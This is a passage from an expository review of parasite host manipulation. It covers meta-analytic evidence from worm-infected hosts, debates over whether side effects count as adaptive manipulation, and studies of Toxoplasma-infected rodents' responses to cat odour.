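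Experimental infection has not become rare in the literature as a whole. Hafer-Hahmann's collection runs to 2023 and includes 85 papers with data from experimental infections and 127 from natural ones. She kept only studies that had uninfected controls and reported enough data to calculate an effect, which may favour more careful work. We also cannot tell from her totals whether the recent decline has continued.

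The studies are also concentrated on a few animals. Of 126 empirical studies that Poulin and Maure counted from the second half of the 2000s, 34 per cent were on two genera of thorny-headed worm, *Polymorphus* and *Pomphorhynchus*, and 39 per cent used the amphipod genus *Gammarus* as host. The amphipods clinging to weed are therefore among the best-studied examples of manipulation, and they may be unusually good ones. Empirical work also became a smaller share of the literature. There were about 15 empirical papers for every review or theoretical paper in 2000–2004, but only two in 2012–2014.

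### What the pooled studies show

Hafer-Hahmann's meta-analysis is an attempt to see what all these studies add up to. It covers 1,635 observations from 207 studies of worms transmitted in the same way. Each observation compares infected hosts with uninfected ones on some aspect of behaviour or appearance, and she put them on a common scale, Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (mean of infected hosts − mean of uninfected hosts) / pooled standard deviation

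She gave *d* a positive sign if the change should make the host easier prey and a negative sign if it should make the host safer. For worms mature enough to infect their next host, the average was 0.72, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.35 to 1.09. If the measurements in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, about three quarters of these hosts are more exposed than the average uninfected one. For immature worms the average was 0.08, with an interval from −0.32 to 0.44, which includes zero.

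One would expect this contrast if selection had shaped the behaviour, since a worm dies if a predator eats its host too early. But older worms are usually larger, and larger worms may do more damage. In the mermithid study, the long worms in earwigs measured between 129 and 263 millimetres and the short ones between 5 and 7.6. Worms that different in size probably make different demands on an earwig. Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism*, give reason to take this seriously. They tested whether a tapeworm alters the behaviour of sticklebacks directly or by draining their energy, which would make the hungry fish take more risks. They put two parasites that would benefit from different host behaviour into the same fish. The result supported energy drain, as did a further experiment with hungry and well-fed fish.

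If worms that took more food from their hosts reached birds more often, selection could favour taking more food for that reason, so the energy drain may not be a by-product. But a worm also takes food to grow, and would do so even if the stickleback's boldness didn't help it reach birds. Late onset alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

If small worms make their hosts safer and large ones make them more exposed, steadily growing damage cannot easily explain both. Hafer and Milinski describe this pattern in copepods that they had bred and infected in the laboratory. When they put worms of different ages in the same host, an infective *Camallanus* completely overrode the effect of a worm that was not yet infective. A sceptic could still propose that early infection makes a copepod sluggish and later infection makes it hungry. Across the whole meta-analysis, immature worms did not clearly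 make their hosts safer, though the effect varied a good deal between pairs of species.

Selective publication could also exaggerate the contrast. The standard error of *d*, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, depends on the number of uninfected and infected animals, *n*ᵤ and *n*ᵢ:

SE = √[(*n*ᵤ + *n*ᵢ) / (*n*ᵤ*n*ᵢ) + *d*² / (2(*n*ᵤ + *n*ᵢ))]

If journals published studies regardless of their results, small studies would vary widely, but their average effect should be close to that of large ones. Hafer-Hahmann found that reported effects rose by about 1.45 for each unit of standard error. On that slope, a study with ten animals in each group would report an effect about 0.45 larger than a study with a hundred in each, a difference of more than half the average effect for mature worms. Part of the slope comes from the formula for the standard error, which includes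 the effect size *d* and so gives larger effects somewhat larger errors. But for immature worms the slope ran the other way, and less precise studies reported that infection made hosts safer. In both cases, the less precise studies tended towards the result that the manipulation hypothesis predicts. Hafer-Hahmann included the standard error in all her models to allow for this, though no adjustment can recover unpublished results.

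Poulin had seen signs of the same problem in 2000. Among 107 comparisons involving parasites that would benefit if a predator ate their host, reported effects shrank over time, with a correlation of −0.39 between effect size and year. He found no significant trend among 30 comparisons involving parasites with no obvious benefit to gain. Researchers and journals may at first have favoured results that supported a fashionable idea. Poulin also suggested that the decline might not reflect bias, because the field began with thorny-headed worms, whose effects are unusually strong, and later studies of other parasites would look weaker by comparison. Hafer-Hahmann found no such decline for mature worms, so the size of reported effects may have stabilised.

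Among mature worms in her data, the average effect was 0.85 in naturally infected hosts and 0.47 in experimentally infected ones. A gap like this would be expected if some of the difference in wild-caught animals existed before infection, although natural infections may also be heavier or older. She could not establish that including infection method improved the model's predictions, so the gap is weak evidence on its own. An effect of 0.47 would still be substantial.

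In the other comparison, which grouped experiments by predator, the average effect across all stages was 0.63 when the experiment included the correct next host or a general sign of danger, 0.47 with a dead-end predator, and 0.29 with no predator, where the interval included zero. Hafer-Hahmann suggests that altering behaviour mainly when a predator is near could help the parasite avoid the disadvantages of odd behaviour when it cannot lead to transmission. Illness could produce the same pattern, because a weak escape response only shows when there is something to escape from. A large difference between the correct predator and a dead-end one would be better evidence of adaptation, but the two averages are close together and the dead-end figure comes from only 20 studies.

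None of these averages measures adaptation. Because biologists disagree about how to separate manipulation from incidental effects, Hafer-Hahmann included any change that could plausibly increase transmission by making the host easier prey, so a worm that simply weakened its host would count. She also had to judge the direction of most effects, since only 34 of the papers measured predation directly. The average effect for mature worms in those papers was 1.04, at least as large as for behaviour in general, which suggests that her judgements were reasonable. It also confirms that mature worms expose their hosts to predators, but not that selection favoured them for doing so.

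She did test some predictions that depend more closely on selection. One comes from mathematical models in which a worm gains little from manipulation if the right predators already eat most of its hosts, so manipulation should be weaker in prey that are easy to catch. She used traits such as the host's size and its place in the food chain as rough measures of this risk, and found no clear relation between these traits and the strength of the effect. That would count against the adaptive explanation if the measures were good. But they are crude, as she acknowledges, and a single figure for a species is a poor guide to the predators in a particular lake.

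The parasites' evolutionary relationships explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in effects. Hafer-Hahmann takes this to fit with manipulation having evolved many times, but it would also fit with many unrelated worms making their hosts ill. Experiments give better evidence that selection can act on these effects. She reports that manipulation changes rapidly when researchers select parasites over several generations. Worms therefore differ in ways that their offspring inherit, as Price's equation requires, but such experiments cannot show what selection favoured in the wild.

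### Zombies and puppeteers

Some biologists think that the language of the field has made weak evidence look stronger. In *When fiction becomes fact*, Doherty (2020) argues that over the previous two decades scientists writing about host manipulation had increasingly used science-fiction metaphors and described parasites as if they were people. He suggests that repeating such language could distort how scientists understand manipulation, and describes well-known cases in which he thinks exaggerated claims are now accepted as fact. One of his keywords is the "illusory truth effect", the tendency to believe a statement because one has heard it often.

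Doherty's evidence for the trend in scientific papers is a count by year. His evidence about the press is less useful. For *When fiction becomes fact*, he searched Google for "parasite" together with "manipulation", "mind", "hijack" or "zombie", picked articles at random from the first five pages of results, and made a word cloud of their headlines. Those search terms favoured headlines that used the metaphors. He suggests only that the metaphors may have changed what researchers believe, which is harder to show than that researchers used them.

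*Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* also suggests that excitement about a precise behavioural "hijack" may have helped feed a myth about that parasite. Hoffmann, in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, objects that the word "manipulation" is imprecise and would rather describe what a microbe does to its host in a given environment. Even sceptics find the metaphors hard to give up. Poulin and Maure, who found no predation test for four out of five suspected manipulators, titled the opening section of their article "Parasites as Puppeteers".

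## Does a benefit that began as a side effect count as manipulation?

Poulin's 1995 criteria separated "true" manipulation from changes that help the parasite but are only by-products of infection. Critics doubted that anyone could draw this line in practice. Lefèvre, Adamo and colleagues explain why in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (2009). A parasite's effect on transmission may accompany some other effect that was the one favoured by past selection, and it is almost impossible to tell now which of the two effects selection favoured.

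In his 2010 review, Poulin called his own criteria too strict. He held that a change in the host is adaptive manipulation if it improves the parasite's transmission and has a genetic basis, even if the benefit is accidental. One of his examples was a flatworm whose larvae live in coral polyps, the small animals that make up a coral colony. Infected polyps turn pink because of their own immune response, and fish eat more of them.

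The coral's colour change fits the 1995 criteria poorly, because it is simple and looks more like inflammation than design. It fits the 2010 view well if the worm's genes make some difference to the colour. But in Sterelny and Griffiths's terms, this shows only that the change is adaptive for the worm now. It is an adaptation only if worms that turned polyps pink left more descendants because of it, and so became common. The colour may even benefit the coral, since colonies can regrow lost polyps and might lose little, or gain, when a fish removes an infected one.

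### What "a genetic basis" has to mean

How far apart the two views are depends on what Poulin's genetic condition requires. Every effect of an infection depends on the parasite's genes in some way, since a parasite with different genes might not infect that host at all. If this were enough to meet the condition, any symptom that happened to help a parasite spread would count as adaptive manipulation.

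A more useful reading is that parasites of the same species differ genetically in how strongly they change the host. If the change also improves transmission, selection already favours it, as long as the benefit to the parasite outweighs any harm. After some generations the effect will be common partly because it helped parasites spread, so a biologist who insists on past selection will also call it an adaptation. On this reading, Poulin's view and the historical view differ mainly on effects that have only just begun to help parasites spread.

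The rabies virus spreads mainly through bites, so making a host aggressive helps it spread, but differences in the virus's genetic code do not explain which hosts become aggressive. Lefèvre and colleagues report that about a quarter of infected people develop a paralytic form without the aggression, and that this form is also common in dogs. In one case, the same rabid dog gave one victim the paralytic form and another the aggressive form. The virus does not concentrate in the brain areas that regulate aggression, and it reaches the same areas in both forms. One suggestion is that the host's immune reaction helps to produce the aggression.

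If aggression depends on the host and not on the virus's genes, a virus that happens to infect an animal prone to aggression will spread further, but its descendants will not inherit the advantage. Selection could still have favoured viruses that cause aggression in a larger share of their hosts. Showing this would require comparing strains that differ in that share. In 2009, two years before the *egt* experiments on caterpillars were published, Lefèvre and colleagues wrote that biologists lacked unequivocal evidence that parasite genes cause any change in host behaviour.

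### A worked example

Suppose a worm lives in copepods and must get into a fish. If infection had no effect on the copepod, the worm's chance of reaching a fish would be 5 per cent. But every worm makes its copepod ill, which raises the chance to 8 per cent. All the worms gain equally from the illness, so it creates no differences in fitness for selection to act on. In Price's equation, the covariance between a worm's effect on its host and the worm's fitness is zero.

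Now a variant appears that also makes its copepod swim towards the light, where more fish feed, and its chance of reaching a fish is 12 per cent. Changing the copepod's behaviour takes energy, so a variant that reaches a fish leaves 10 per cent fewer offspring than an ordinary worm that does. Poulin (1994), in *The evolution of parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, made this sort of trade-off central to his theory. Energy that a parasite uses to change its host's behaviour is often not available for functions such as growth, so selection should favour the best amount of manipulation rather than the greatest.

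If we count an ordinary worm's offspring after a successful transmission as 1, the two kinds of worm can expect to leave:

ordinary worm: 0.08 × 1 = 0.08

variant: 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.108

The variant leaves 35 per cent more offspring on average, despite its drawback, so it spreads. If its offspring inherit the effect and the variant starts as 1 worm in 100, it will make up about 17 per cent of the population after ten generations and 80 per cent after twenty.

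Once the variant has taken over, infection raises the chance of transmission from 5 to 12 per cent. Three of those seven percentage points are a by-product of illness, and the other four are there because selection favoured the variant. A predation test that compared infected copepods with healthy ones would measure the whole difference but could not separate the two parts. To separate them, a biologist would need worms without the variant. Gene editing could in principle supply these, and *Host Manipulation, Gene Editing, and Non-Traditional Model Organisms* (2022) recommends removing candidate genes from parasites for this reason, though it warns that parasites are hard to work with because they need a host to develop.

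On Poulin's later view, all seven points could count as adaptive manipulation if the illness also had a genetic basis. On the historical view, only the four points do, at least at first. The other three could become an adaptation later, even if they never grew. Suppose a mutant worm appears that doesn't make its copepod ill. Its chance of transmission falls from 8 to 5 per cent, so it would need to leave 60 per cent more offspring each time it reached a fish to keep up with the ordinary worms. If it doesn't, the mutant dies out, and from then on the illness persists partly because it helps worms reach fish. But if the illness is an unavoidable result of the worm's feeding, no such mutant can arise, and the benefit stays a by-product, like the snow that Williams's fox flattens.

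A by-product can also prevent manipulation from evolving. Suppose that illness alone brought 40 per cent of worms to a fish, and that the variant still added four percentage points at the same fitness cost. Its relative success would be 0.44 × 0.9 = 0.396, against 0.40 for an ordinary worm, so it would slowly die out. Poulin's 1994 analysis likewise predicts that parasites should invest more in manipulation when they would seldom reach the next host without it. It also predicts more investment where infection is common, infected hosts do not live long, parasites produce fewer offspring, and few parasites share a host.

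When one parasite manipulates its host, other parasites in the same host can also benefit. Vickery and Poulin (2009) used game theory to explore the consequences in *The evolution of host manipulation by parasites*. In the example, if one variant and one ordinary worm share a copepod, both have a 12 per cent chance of reaching a fish, but manipulation reduces only the variant's reproduction. The variant can therefore expect 0.108 offspring and the ordinary worm 0.12. If every copepod carried one worm of each kind, the variant would become less common, even though it made the copepods easier to catch.

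### Active and passive manipulation

The example leaves out how the worm makes its copepod swim to the light. The worm might secrete a chemical that acts on the copepod's nervous system, or it might only press on an organ and trigger an existing response. Parasitologists call it active manipulation when the parasite produces a specific signal that directs the host, and passive manipulation when infection itself triggers an existing host response that benefits the parasite. The coral seems to be a passive case, since the polyp's own defences produce the colour.

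Some authors would not call this manipulation. The textbook chapter *Behavioral Parasitology* uses "alteration" for any change in behaviour that a parasite causes, and keeps "manipulation" for cases where the parasite actively changes behaviour to benefit itself. In *Zombies without puppeteers*, the biologist Philip Starks thinks passive manipulation should be the null model, the explanation that researchers must rule out before they propose a special signal.

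He applies this to the paper wasps that carry *Xenos vesparum*. Infected workers desert their nests, gather, survive the winter and later join established colonies, where the parasite can infect the young. Starks points out that uninfected wasps already do most of these things. Some females that emerge early leave the nest, gather with others and overwinter, and in spring some females take over nests that others built. Other researchers found that gene activity in the brains of infected workers had shifted towards the pattern of future queens. The parasite may therefore switch on a future queen's routine in a worker, and at the wrong time. Nobody seems to have documented the whole sequence in a single uninfected wasp, however. Starks accepts this, but thinks that finding the separate behaviours in uninfected wasps still shifts the burden of proof to those who claim active control.

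He uses the nylon implants to illustrate a passive trigger. His laboratory inserted a sterile filament 2 millimetres long between two plates of a worker's abdomen, roughly imitating a female parasite, whose body protrudes from the wasp. Control wasps were anaesthetised, weighed and prodded in the same way but got no implant. A field enclosure held 13 nests, each with one implanted worker and one control. Six of the implanted wasps deserted, compared with one of the controls.

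These numbers are small. An old presentation slide gives a probability of 0.0412 that chance would produce such a difference, but Starks recovered only the counts, not the original test. If we ignore the pairing of wasps by nest, Fisher's exact test gives about 0.07 for a difference this large in either direction. The implants may well have caused the desertion, but a repeat with more nests could easily show a much smaller effect.

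The evidence that implants reduce energy use is harder to check because Starks no longer has the table of measurements. The archived figure shows a larger fall in carbon dioxide output, which indicates lower energy use, in 34 implanted wasps than in 16 controls. Starks also reports that the fall was not clearly related to how strongly a wasp had coated its implant in melanin, a sign of immune defence, though only 19 wasps were included in that comparison. He describes all of these observations as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive results.

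Starks also warns that a nylon thread doesn't feed, reproduce or secrete anything, so the experiment cannot show that *Xenos* does nothing active. The implant may have made the wasps lethargic and withdrawn from other wasps, a general sickness response that injuries cause in many invertebrates. He thinks this strengthens his hypothesis, because a parasite could exploit a general response. That is possible, but the wasps' gathering would still need another explanation.

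Starks proposes several experiments to separate the possibilities. One would put implants in different parts of the abdomen. If wasps desert wherever the implant is, a general injury response is the simpler explanation. If desertion depends on the implant being where *Xenos* protrudes, that would suggest a more specific trigger. Researchers could also compare wasps that keep an implant with wasps that are only punctured, since the original controls had no puncture wound. Applying extracts of the parasite to wasps without implants would test for a chemical signal. The most informative experiment would compare gene activity in the brains of infected wasps, implanted wasps, controls and uninfected females that leave their nests naturally. If infected brains resembled those of natural leavers, that would suggest the parasite triggers a state that wasps can reach without it.

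Starks suggests one test that needs no implants. If the host responds once infection passes some threshold, extra parasites should add little, but if the parasites actively control the host, each additional one might increase the effect. He concedes that neither prediction is firm, because illness could also worsen with each parasite, and a chemical signal could reach its full effect with just one.

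A parasite that produces a signal still depends on the host's own biology. Caterpillars infected with one baculovirus climb because they are drawn to light. *Host Manipulation, Gene Editing, and Non-Traditional Model Organisms* describes an experiment in which researchers disabled three caterpillar genes that affect vision and become more active after infection. Infected caterpillars with these genes disabled climbed significantly less. The virus evidently relies on the caterpillar's vision to make it climb, whatever the virus itself contributes.

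According to the same article, biologists should be able to find "manipulation genes" in any parasite that truly manipulates its host. This prediction fits active manipulation better than passive manipulation. If a worm manipulates its host just by lodging in the right place, the relevant genes may be ones that affect where it settles or how large it grows, and nobody would recognise their role in manipulation from their products.

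Whether manipulation is active or passive does not show whether selection favoured it. Passive manipulation can be an adaptation if worms that settled where they would trigger the response left more descendants than worms that settled elsewhere. An active signal's effect on behaviour can be only a by-product, as may be true of the *egt* enzyme in caterpillars. Starks suggests that passive manipulation may be the ancestral condition, from which parasites evolved ways to prolong or refine a response that at first they only provoked. *Neural strategies in parasitic manipulation* (2025) similarly treats by-products as possible precursors of adaptive strategies. In the worked example, this change from by-product to adaptation would be the step from 8 to 12 per cent.

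### When the host is doing its best

In the wasps and the coral, the host's response might be an unhelpful reflex, but a host can also put itself in danger because that is its best option. Jensen, Weidner and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive host responses to infection can resemble parasitic manipulation*, used a mathematical model to work out how a young fish should behave if a parasite takes some of its energy and does nothing else to it. Any change in the fish's behaviour in this model must therefore be the fish's own response.

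The model fish has three hormone systems, which control its appetite, growth and metabolism. Each week it can adjust them according to its length, its energy reserves and how much food there is. Searching for food raises its risk of being eaten, and so does using a lot of oxygen, because that leaves less for escape. Growing larger lowers the risk. The researchers computed the hormone levels that gave the fish the best chance of surviving to adulthood, both for uninfected fish and for fish whose parasites took energy at different rates. The highest rate was three quarters of the fish's standard metabolic rate, which is roughly what it uses at rest. The researchers then simulated fish with poor, intermediate and rich food supplies.

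As the parasite took more energy, the best-adapted fish raised its appetite and metabolism, foraged more, and put more into the reserves that protect it against starvation. Where food was rich, heavily infected fish grew faster than uninfected ones, and with intermediate food the difference was smaller. Where food was poor, they grew more slowly than uninfected fish but still took greater risks. Predators ate more of the infected fish. Parasitologists often treat fast growth, bold foraging and high predation as signs of manipulation, but here all three came from the host's own best response to infection.

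The researchers also calculated that a parasite still developing in the fish would gain the most energy over the fish's life by taking an intermediate amount, because greedier parasites would lose their hosts too soon. A parasite ready to move to its next host would do better the more it took. So a parasite that became greedier when it was ready to move would change the fish's behaviour with exactly the timing that biologists take as evidence of manipulation.

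As with the tapeworms that drain sticklebacks, selection could favour this greed for its effect on transmission, even though the behaviour began as the fish's best response. Jensen and colleagues did not model the parasite's evolution, so their results do not show that it would. They also count every death of the fish as successful transmission. Most deaths in the model come from predators that catch foraging fish, but in a real lake many of those predators would be dead-end hosts.

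A model of this kind shows what could happen if its assumptions hold, not that any real fish behaves this way for this reason. A particularly important assumption is that the fish cannot get rid of its parasite. Sticklebacks infected with *Schistocephalus solidus* provide some support for the model, because their growth reverses as it predicts. In one laboratory study where they had as much food as they wanted, infected fish grew faster than uninfected fish, but studies in natural conditions, where there is probably less food, found that infected fish grew more slowly.

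The study also shows that the answer depends on the definition of manipulation. Jensen and colleagues count a change as manipulation only if it benefits the parasite and harms the host's fitness. The model fish's foraging doesn't qualify, because a fish that stayed hidden would do worse. On Poulin's 2010 view, it could qualify if parasites differed genetically in how much energy they took. Lefèvre and colleagues describe a middle position, in which some altered behaviour is a compromise. A host may do better by going along with its parasite than by resisting, as when the parasite punishes resistance, which they call a "mafia-like" strategy. They conclude that even a change that clearly benefits the parasite isn't always part of its extended phenotype.

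### Four questions about one behaviour

Some of these disagreements arise because biologists are answering different questions, and an answer to one does not compete with an answer to another. In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour, distinguished four questions that can be asked about any behaviour. According to *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018), biologists now usually call them mechanism (how the behaviour works), ontogeny (how it develops during an individual's life), phylogeny (its evolutionary history) and adaptive significance (how it helps the animal survive and reproduce). For the coral, one could ask what chemistry turns the polyp pink, when during the infection this happens, whether corals turned pink when injured before the worm existed, and whether the colour helps the worm get into a fish.

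*The Adaptiveness of Host Behavioural Manipulation Assessed Using Tinbergen's Four Questions* (Bhattarai, Doherty and colleagues, 2021) compares Poulin's criteria with the four questions one to one. Fitness corresponds to adaptive significance, and convergence to evolutionary history. The complexity of a change and its fit to the parasite's needs are harder to place. Both bear on mechanism, and timing, which is part of that fit, also bears on development. The researchers conclude that to judge whether manipulation is adaptive, biologists need to study how it works as well as why it evolved.

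This resolves part of the dispute. The claims that a wasp deserts its nest because of an injury and that it deserts because this helps the parasite may both be true, since the first describes the mechanism and the second the benefit. "Side effect" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that the parasite has no special means of producing the effect, which is a claim about mechanism, or that selection never favoured the effect, which is a claim about history. A passive effect that selection has favoured is a side effect only in the first sense.

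The scheme doesn't settle whether a present benefit is enough to make a trait an adaptation, and biologists who use it differ on which of its questions covers past selection. In work on human evolution, *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* puts a behaviour's original function under evolutionary history and uses the question of function only for what the behaviour does now. *Through Time and Across Traits* uses the question of function to ask what selective problem a trait solves, which is closer to asking why selection favoured it. Poulin's 2010 view and the historical view are different answers to the same question, so separating the scheme's questions cannot reconcile them.

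The scheme also does not supply missing evidence. *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection* finds that researchers on that much-studied parasite have made real progress on only one of the four questions, mechanism. Poulin still held in 2018, writing with Herbison and Lagrue, that researchers must rule out other explanations to confirm that a parasite adaptively manipulates behaviour. This is compatible with his 2010 view if the other explanation is that the host alone produces the change, but harder to reconcile with it if the other explanation is a by-product that has a genetic basis and helps the parasite.

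The historical view helps biologists predict what happens when a benefit disappears. Suppose that the fish in the worked example stop feeding near the light, so the variant's chance of transmission falls to 8 per cent, the same as an ordinary worm's. Changing the host's behaviour still reduces the variant's reproduction by 10 per cent, so it now leaves 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.072 against 0.08, and the ratio of variants to ordinary worms falls by 10 per cent each generation. The illness persists, because causing it never reduced any worm's reproduction. A biologist who had classed both effects as adaptive manipulation would have no reason to expect only the change in swimming to fade.

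## Does Toxoplasma manipulate rodents into approaching cats?

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can infect any mammal or bird but reproduces sexually only in the intestines of domestic and wild cats. Since the late 1990s, researchers have reported that infected rats and mice lose their fear of the smell of cat urine and sometimes approach it. This is probably the best-known claim of host manipulation in a mammal, partly because the parasite also forms cysts in human brains. Few researchers doubt that infection changes how rodents behave, but they disagree about whether it affects only their response to cats, and whether selection favoured the change because it helped the parasite's ancestors get into cats.

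### How the parasite gets from host to host

An infected cat sheds tough, egg-like capsules called oocysts in its faeces, which can survive in soil for months. When a mouse swallows one, the parasite multiplies rapidly and spreads through the body. Within a few weeks it settles into a slow-growing form inside cysts, mainly in nerve and muscle cells, where it can stay for the rest of the mouse's life. If a cat eats the mouse, the parasites reproduce sexually in the cat's gut. According to the American Society for Microbiology's *Toxoplasma Made Me Do It* (2026), linoleic acid, a fatty acid, triggers this stage. Other mammals have a gut enzyme that breaks the acid down, but cats lack it.

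So far this resembles the life cycle of the thorny-headed worm in the amphipod. But *Toxoplasma* can also reproduce asexually in any of its hosts and spread without cats. A fox that eats an infected mouse can become infected, so the fox is not strictly a dead-end host. An infected mother can pass the parasite to her young.

Worth, Lymbery and Thompson (2013), in *Adaptive host manipulation by Toxoplasma gondii*, argued that the parasite may not need cats or sexual reproduction to persist. If so, selection for getting into a cat may have been too weak to produce manipulation. Transmission from mother to young weakens the case for manipulation most, because a mouse that dies early has fewer young to infect. Suppose a change in behaviour makes a cat 20 per cent more likely to eat the mouse but infects 10 per cent fewer young. If half of the parasite's descendants come through cats and half through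 mothers, the parasite gains 10 per cent through cats and loses 5 per cent through mothers, so selection favours the change. If only a quarter come through cats, the gain is 5 per cent and the loss 7.5 per cent, so selection opposes it. Nobody knows the real proportions, which probably differ from place to place.

Infection from soil does not weaken the case in the same way, because cats shed the oocysts found in soil. *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association* (Vyas, 2015) adds that plant-eating animals cannot catch the parasite by eating another host, so the parasite needs cats to reach them.

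Worth and colleagues also pointed to the parasite's DNA, according to *The Great Puppet-Master Debate* (Zimmer 2013), an article about their paper and the replies to it. Surveys find much cloning and little mixing of genes, which suggests that the parasite seldom passes through cats, where it reproduces sexually. Michael Eisen, a Berkeley biologist, replied that if the parasite did so well without sex in cats, it was hard to see why it still carried so much genetic machinery for it. The DNA evidence is also ambiguous, because a lineage could pass through cats often and still look like a clone. A mouse infected only once carries copies of a single strain, and when a cat eats that mouse, those copies mate with one another and produce offspring almost identical to themselves.

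### The odour experiments

The phenomenon takes its name from *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* (Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald, 2000). Laboratories still use the study's kind of test, in which a rat roams an enclosure with a different smell in each corner, such as cat urine, rabbit urine, its own scent and plain water. Uninfected rats avoided the areas that smelled of cat. Infected rats did not, and "in some cases" they preferred them. The researchers argued that such a selective change suggested the parasite had a subtle effect on the rat's brain.

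Vyas, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Behavioral changes induced by Toxoplasma infection of rodents are highly specific*, tested how selectively the parasite changes behavior. The brain circuits for innate fear of predators overlap with those for anxiety and learned fear, so crude damage should affect all three. The researchers injected rats with the parasite and, about a month later, put them in a circular arena for an hour with bobcat urine in one quadrant and rabbit urine in another. They scored each rat by dividing its time in the bobcat quadrant by its total time in the two scented quadrants, so a rat with no preference would score 0.5. The ten uninfected rats averaged 0.345 and the ten infected rats 0.611.

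This ratio makes the attraction look stronger than the underlying times do. Infected rats spent 16.6 per cent of the trial in the bobcat quadrant, against 10.4 per cent for uninfected rats, and 9.9 per cent in the rabbit quadrant, against 23.0 per cent. The larger change was the drop in time near rabbit urine, which signals no danger. The rise near bobcat urine is only about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could easily account for it. Infected rats also tended to stay closer to the bobcat urine, so the loss of avoidance is probably real, but the attraction is less certain. In mice, infection raised the ratio from 0.144 to 0.435, which is a loss of aversion without attraction.

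In the other tests, infected and uninfected rats were alike in how much they avoided the centre of an open arena, how much they froze at a tone previously paired with electric shocks, and how well they learned the way to a hidden platform in water. Infected mice were as wary as uninfected mice of food with an unfamiliar smell. This is good evidence that the infected animals were not generally ill. But when the researchers gave five infected and five uninfected rats a towel and collar that smelled strongly of cat, both groups stayed away, scoring 0.075 and 0.056. These items arguably smell more like a real cat than drops of urine do, so the urine test is weaker evidence of how infected rats would behave on meeting a cat.

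Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013), in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, asked whether the change in behavior outlasts the infection. Most earlier work had used Type II strains, which cause severe brain inflammation in mice. The researchers used a milder Type III strain and a Type I strain engineered to lack the genes that make it deadly. They put ten mice per group in enclosures with a dish of bobcat or rabbit urine at one end, and recorded their movements for an hour at three weeks, two months and four months after infection. Uninfected mice avoided the bobcat urine. All the infected mice had lost this aversion at every time point. With rabbit urine, they moved around and kept to the edges as much as uninfected mice did.

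At the end, the researchers could find no parasites in the brains of mice infected with the weakened Type I strain, and these brains had as many immune cells as those of uninfected mice. Earlier in the infection, some of the brains had contained parasites, and immune cells had briefly increased. Ingram and colleagues concluded that infection may permanently change the brain within the first three weeks, so that the behaviour no longer depends on cysts or continuing inflammation.

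If natural strains behaved like this one, the mouse would keep risking its life after the parasite had little left to gain from a cat eating it. But Ingram and colleagues did not check muscle for cysts, and natural strains generally do persist in the brain. Studying a strain without its virulence genes shows how the change can arise, but little about what selection favoured.

The largest challenge to the idea that the effect is specific came from Boillat and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*. They infected male mice with a Type II strain and ran a long series of tests with 7 to 37 animals per group. Infected mice spent more time on the exposed arms of a raised maze, kept exploring after uninfected mice had lost interest, and readily touched an experimenter's gloved hand, which uninfected mice tended to avoid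 or bury in bedding. When the researchers put an anaesthetised rat, a predator of mice, in an open compartment, uninfected mice stayed in their hideaway, while infected mice were more willing to come out.

Boillat and colleagues found that infected mice seemed attracted to bobcat urine when it was tested alone. In an arena with four compartments smelling of bobcat, fox, guinea pig and the mouse's own bedding, infected mice left their own bedding more readily and spent more time with the fox and guinea pig smells, but showed no particular interest in the bobcat smell. If the researchers had run only the first test, they would have reported a "fatal attraction" to cats, as other studies have.

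A weakness of the four-compartment test is that uninfected mice investigated the bobcat, fox and guinea pig smells almost equally, so they showed no special fear of cats that infection could remove. The live-rat test does not have this problem and is the stronger evidence that infected mice lose their fear of predators in general.

Researchers who defend an effect specific to cats say that mice are a poor choice of animal. Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) argue in *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour* that infected mice often become ill, while rats usually look healthy and change in subtler ways. Vyas and colleagues also state that infected rodents still avoid dog urine. But tests comparing rats' responses to cats and other predators are not decisive either. In *Toxoplasma gondii induced cognitive impairment in rats via dysregulation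 of dopamine receptors*, infected rats spent about 40 per cent longer near cat urine than near dog urine, but the uncertainty around each average was larger than the difference between them.

Results also conflict on behaviour unrelated to cats, such as fear of novelty. *Effect of Toxoplasma gondii upon neophobic behaviour in wild brown rats* (Webster, Brunton and MacDonald) reports that infected rats feared novelty less in three of the four groups studied. According to *Beyond Latency*, infected male mice in early maze experiments were less responsive to novelty. Joanne Webster, who worked on both the wild rats and the "fatal attraction" experiment, told Zimmer that many of the conflicts may come from comparing wild rodents with laboratory animals, which breeders have kept away from cats for decades. She may be right, but several of the conflicting experiments used laboratory animals.

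### How infection might change behaviour

Researchers have proposed that the parasite alters dopamine signalling, that its cysts gather in the amygdala, that inflammation disturbs the brain, or that infection changes hormones. They have tested the dopamine idea and, less cleanly, the inflammation idea by deleting parasite genes.

*Toxoplasma* has two genes, *AAH1* and *AAH2*, for enzymes that help make dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to each other. Cultured nerve cells released much more dopamine when infected. Haloperidol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, prevented the change in behaviour in infected rats. But haloperidol also acts against the parasite in the laboratory, so it may have worked by reducing the infection.

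Two groups deleted *AAH2* and found that the parasite's effects on mice remained. One looked at risk-taking in female mice, and the other at how mice responded to amphetamine and cocaine. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues object that these parasites still had a working *AAH1*, which could supply the enzyme. The criticism is fair, since neither group tested a parasite lacking both genes in these experiments.

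Calvo-Urbano and colleagues instead engineered parasites to make more of the enzyme than usual. They compared 24 uninfected rats with 23 that carried the natural strain and 38 that carried engineered strains, of which 12 had a strain with a normal enzyme level, 11 a moderate one and 15 a high one. In the four-corner test, uninfected rats spent less time near cat urine than rats with any of the engineered strains, and among those strains the time increased with enzyme level. Infected rats also slowed down in the cat corner, though they did not enter it noticeably more often.

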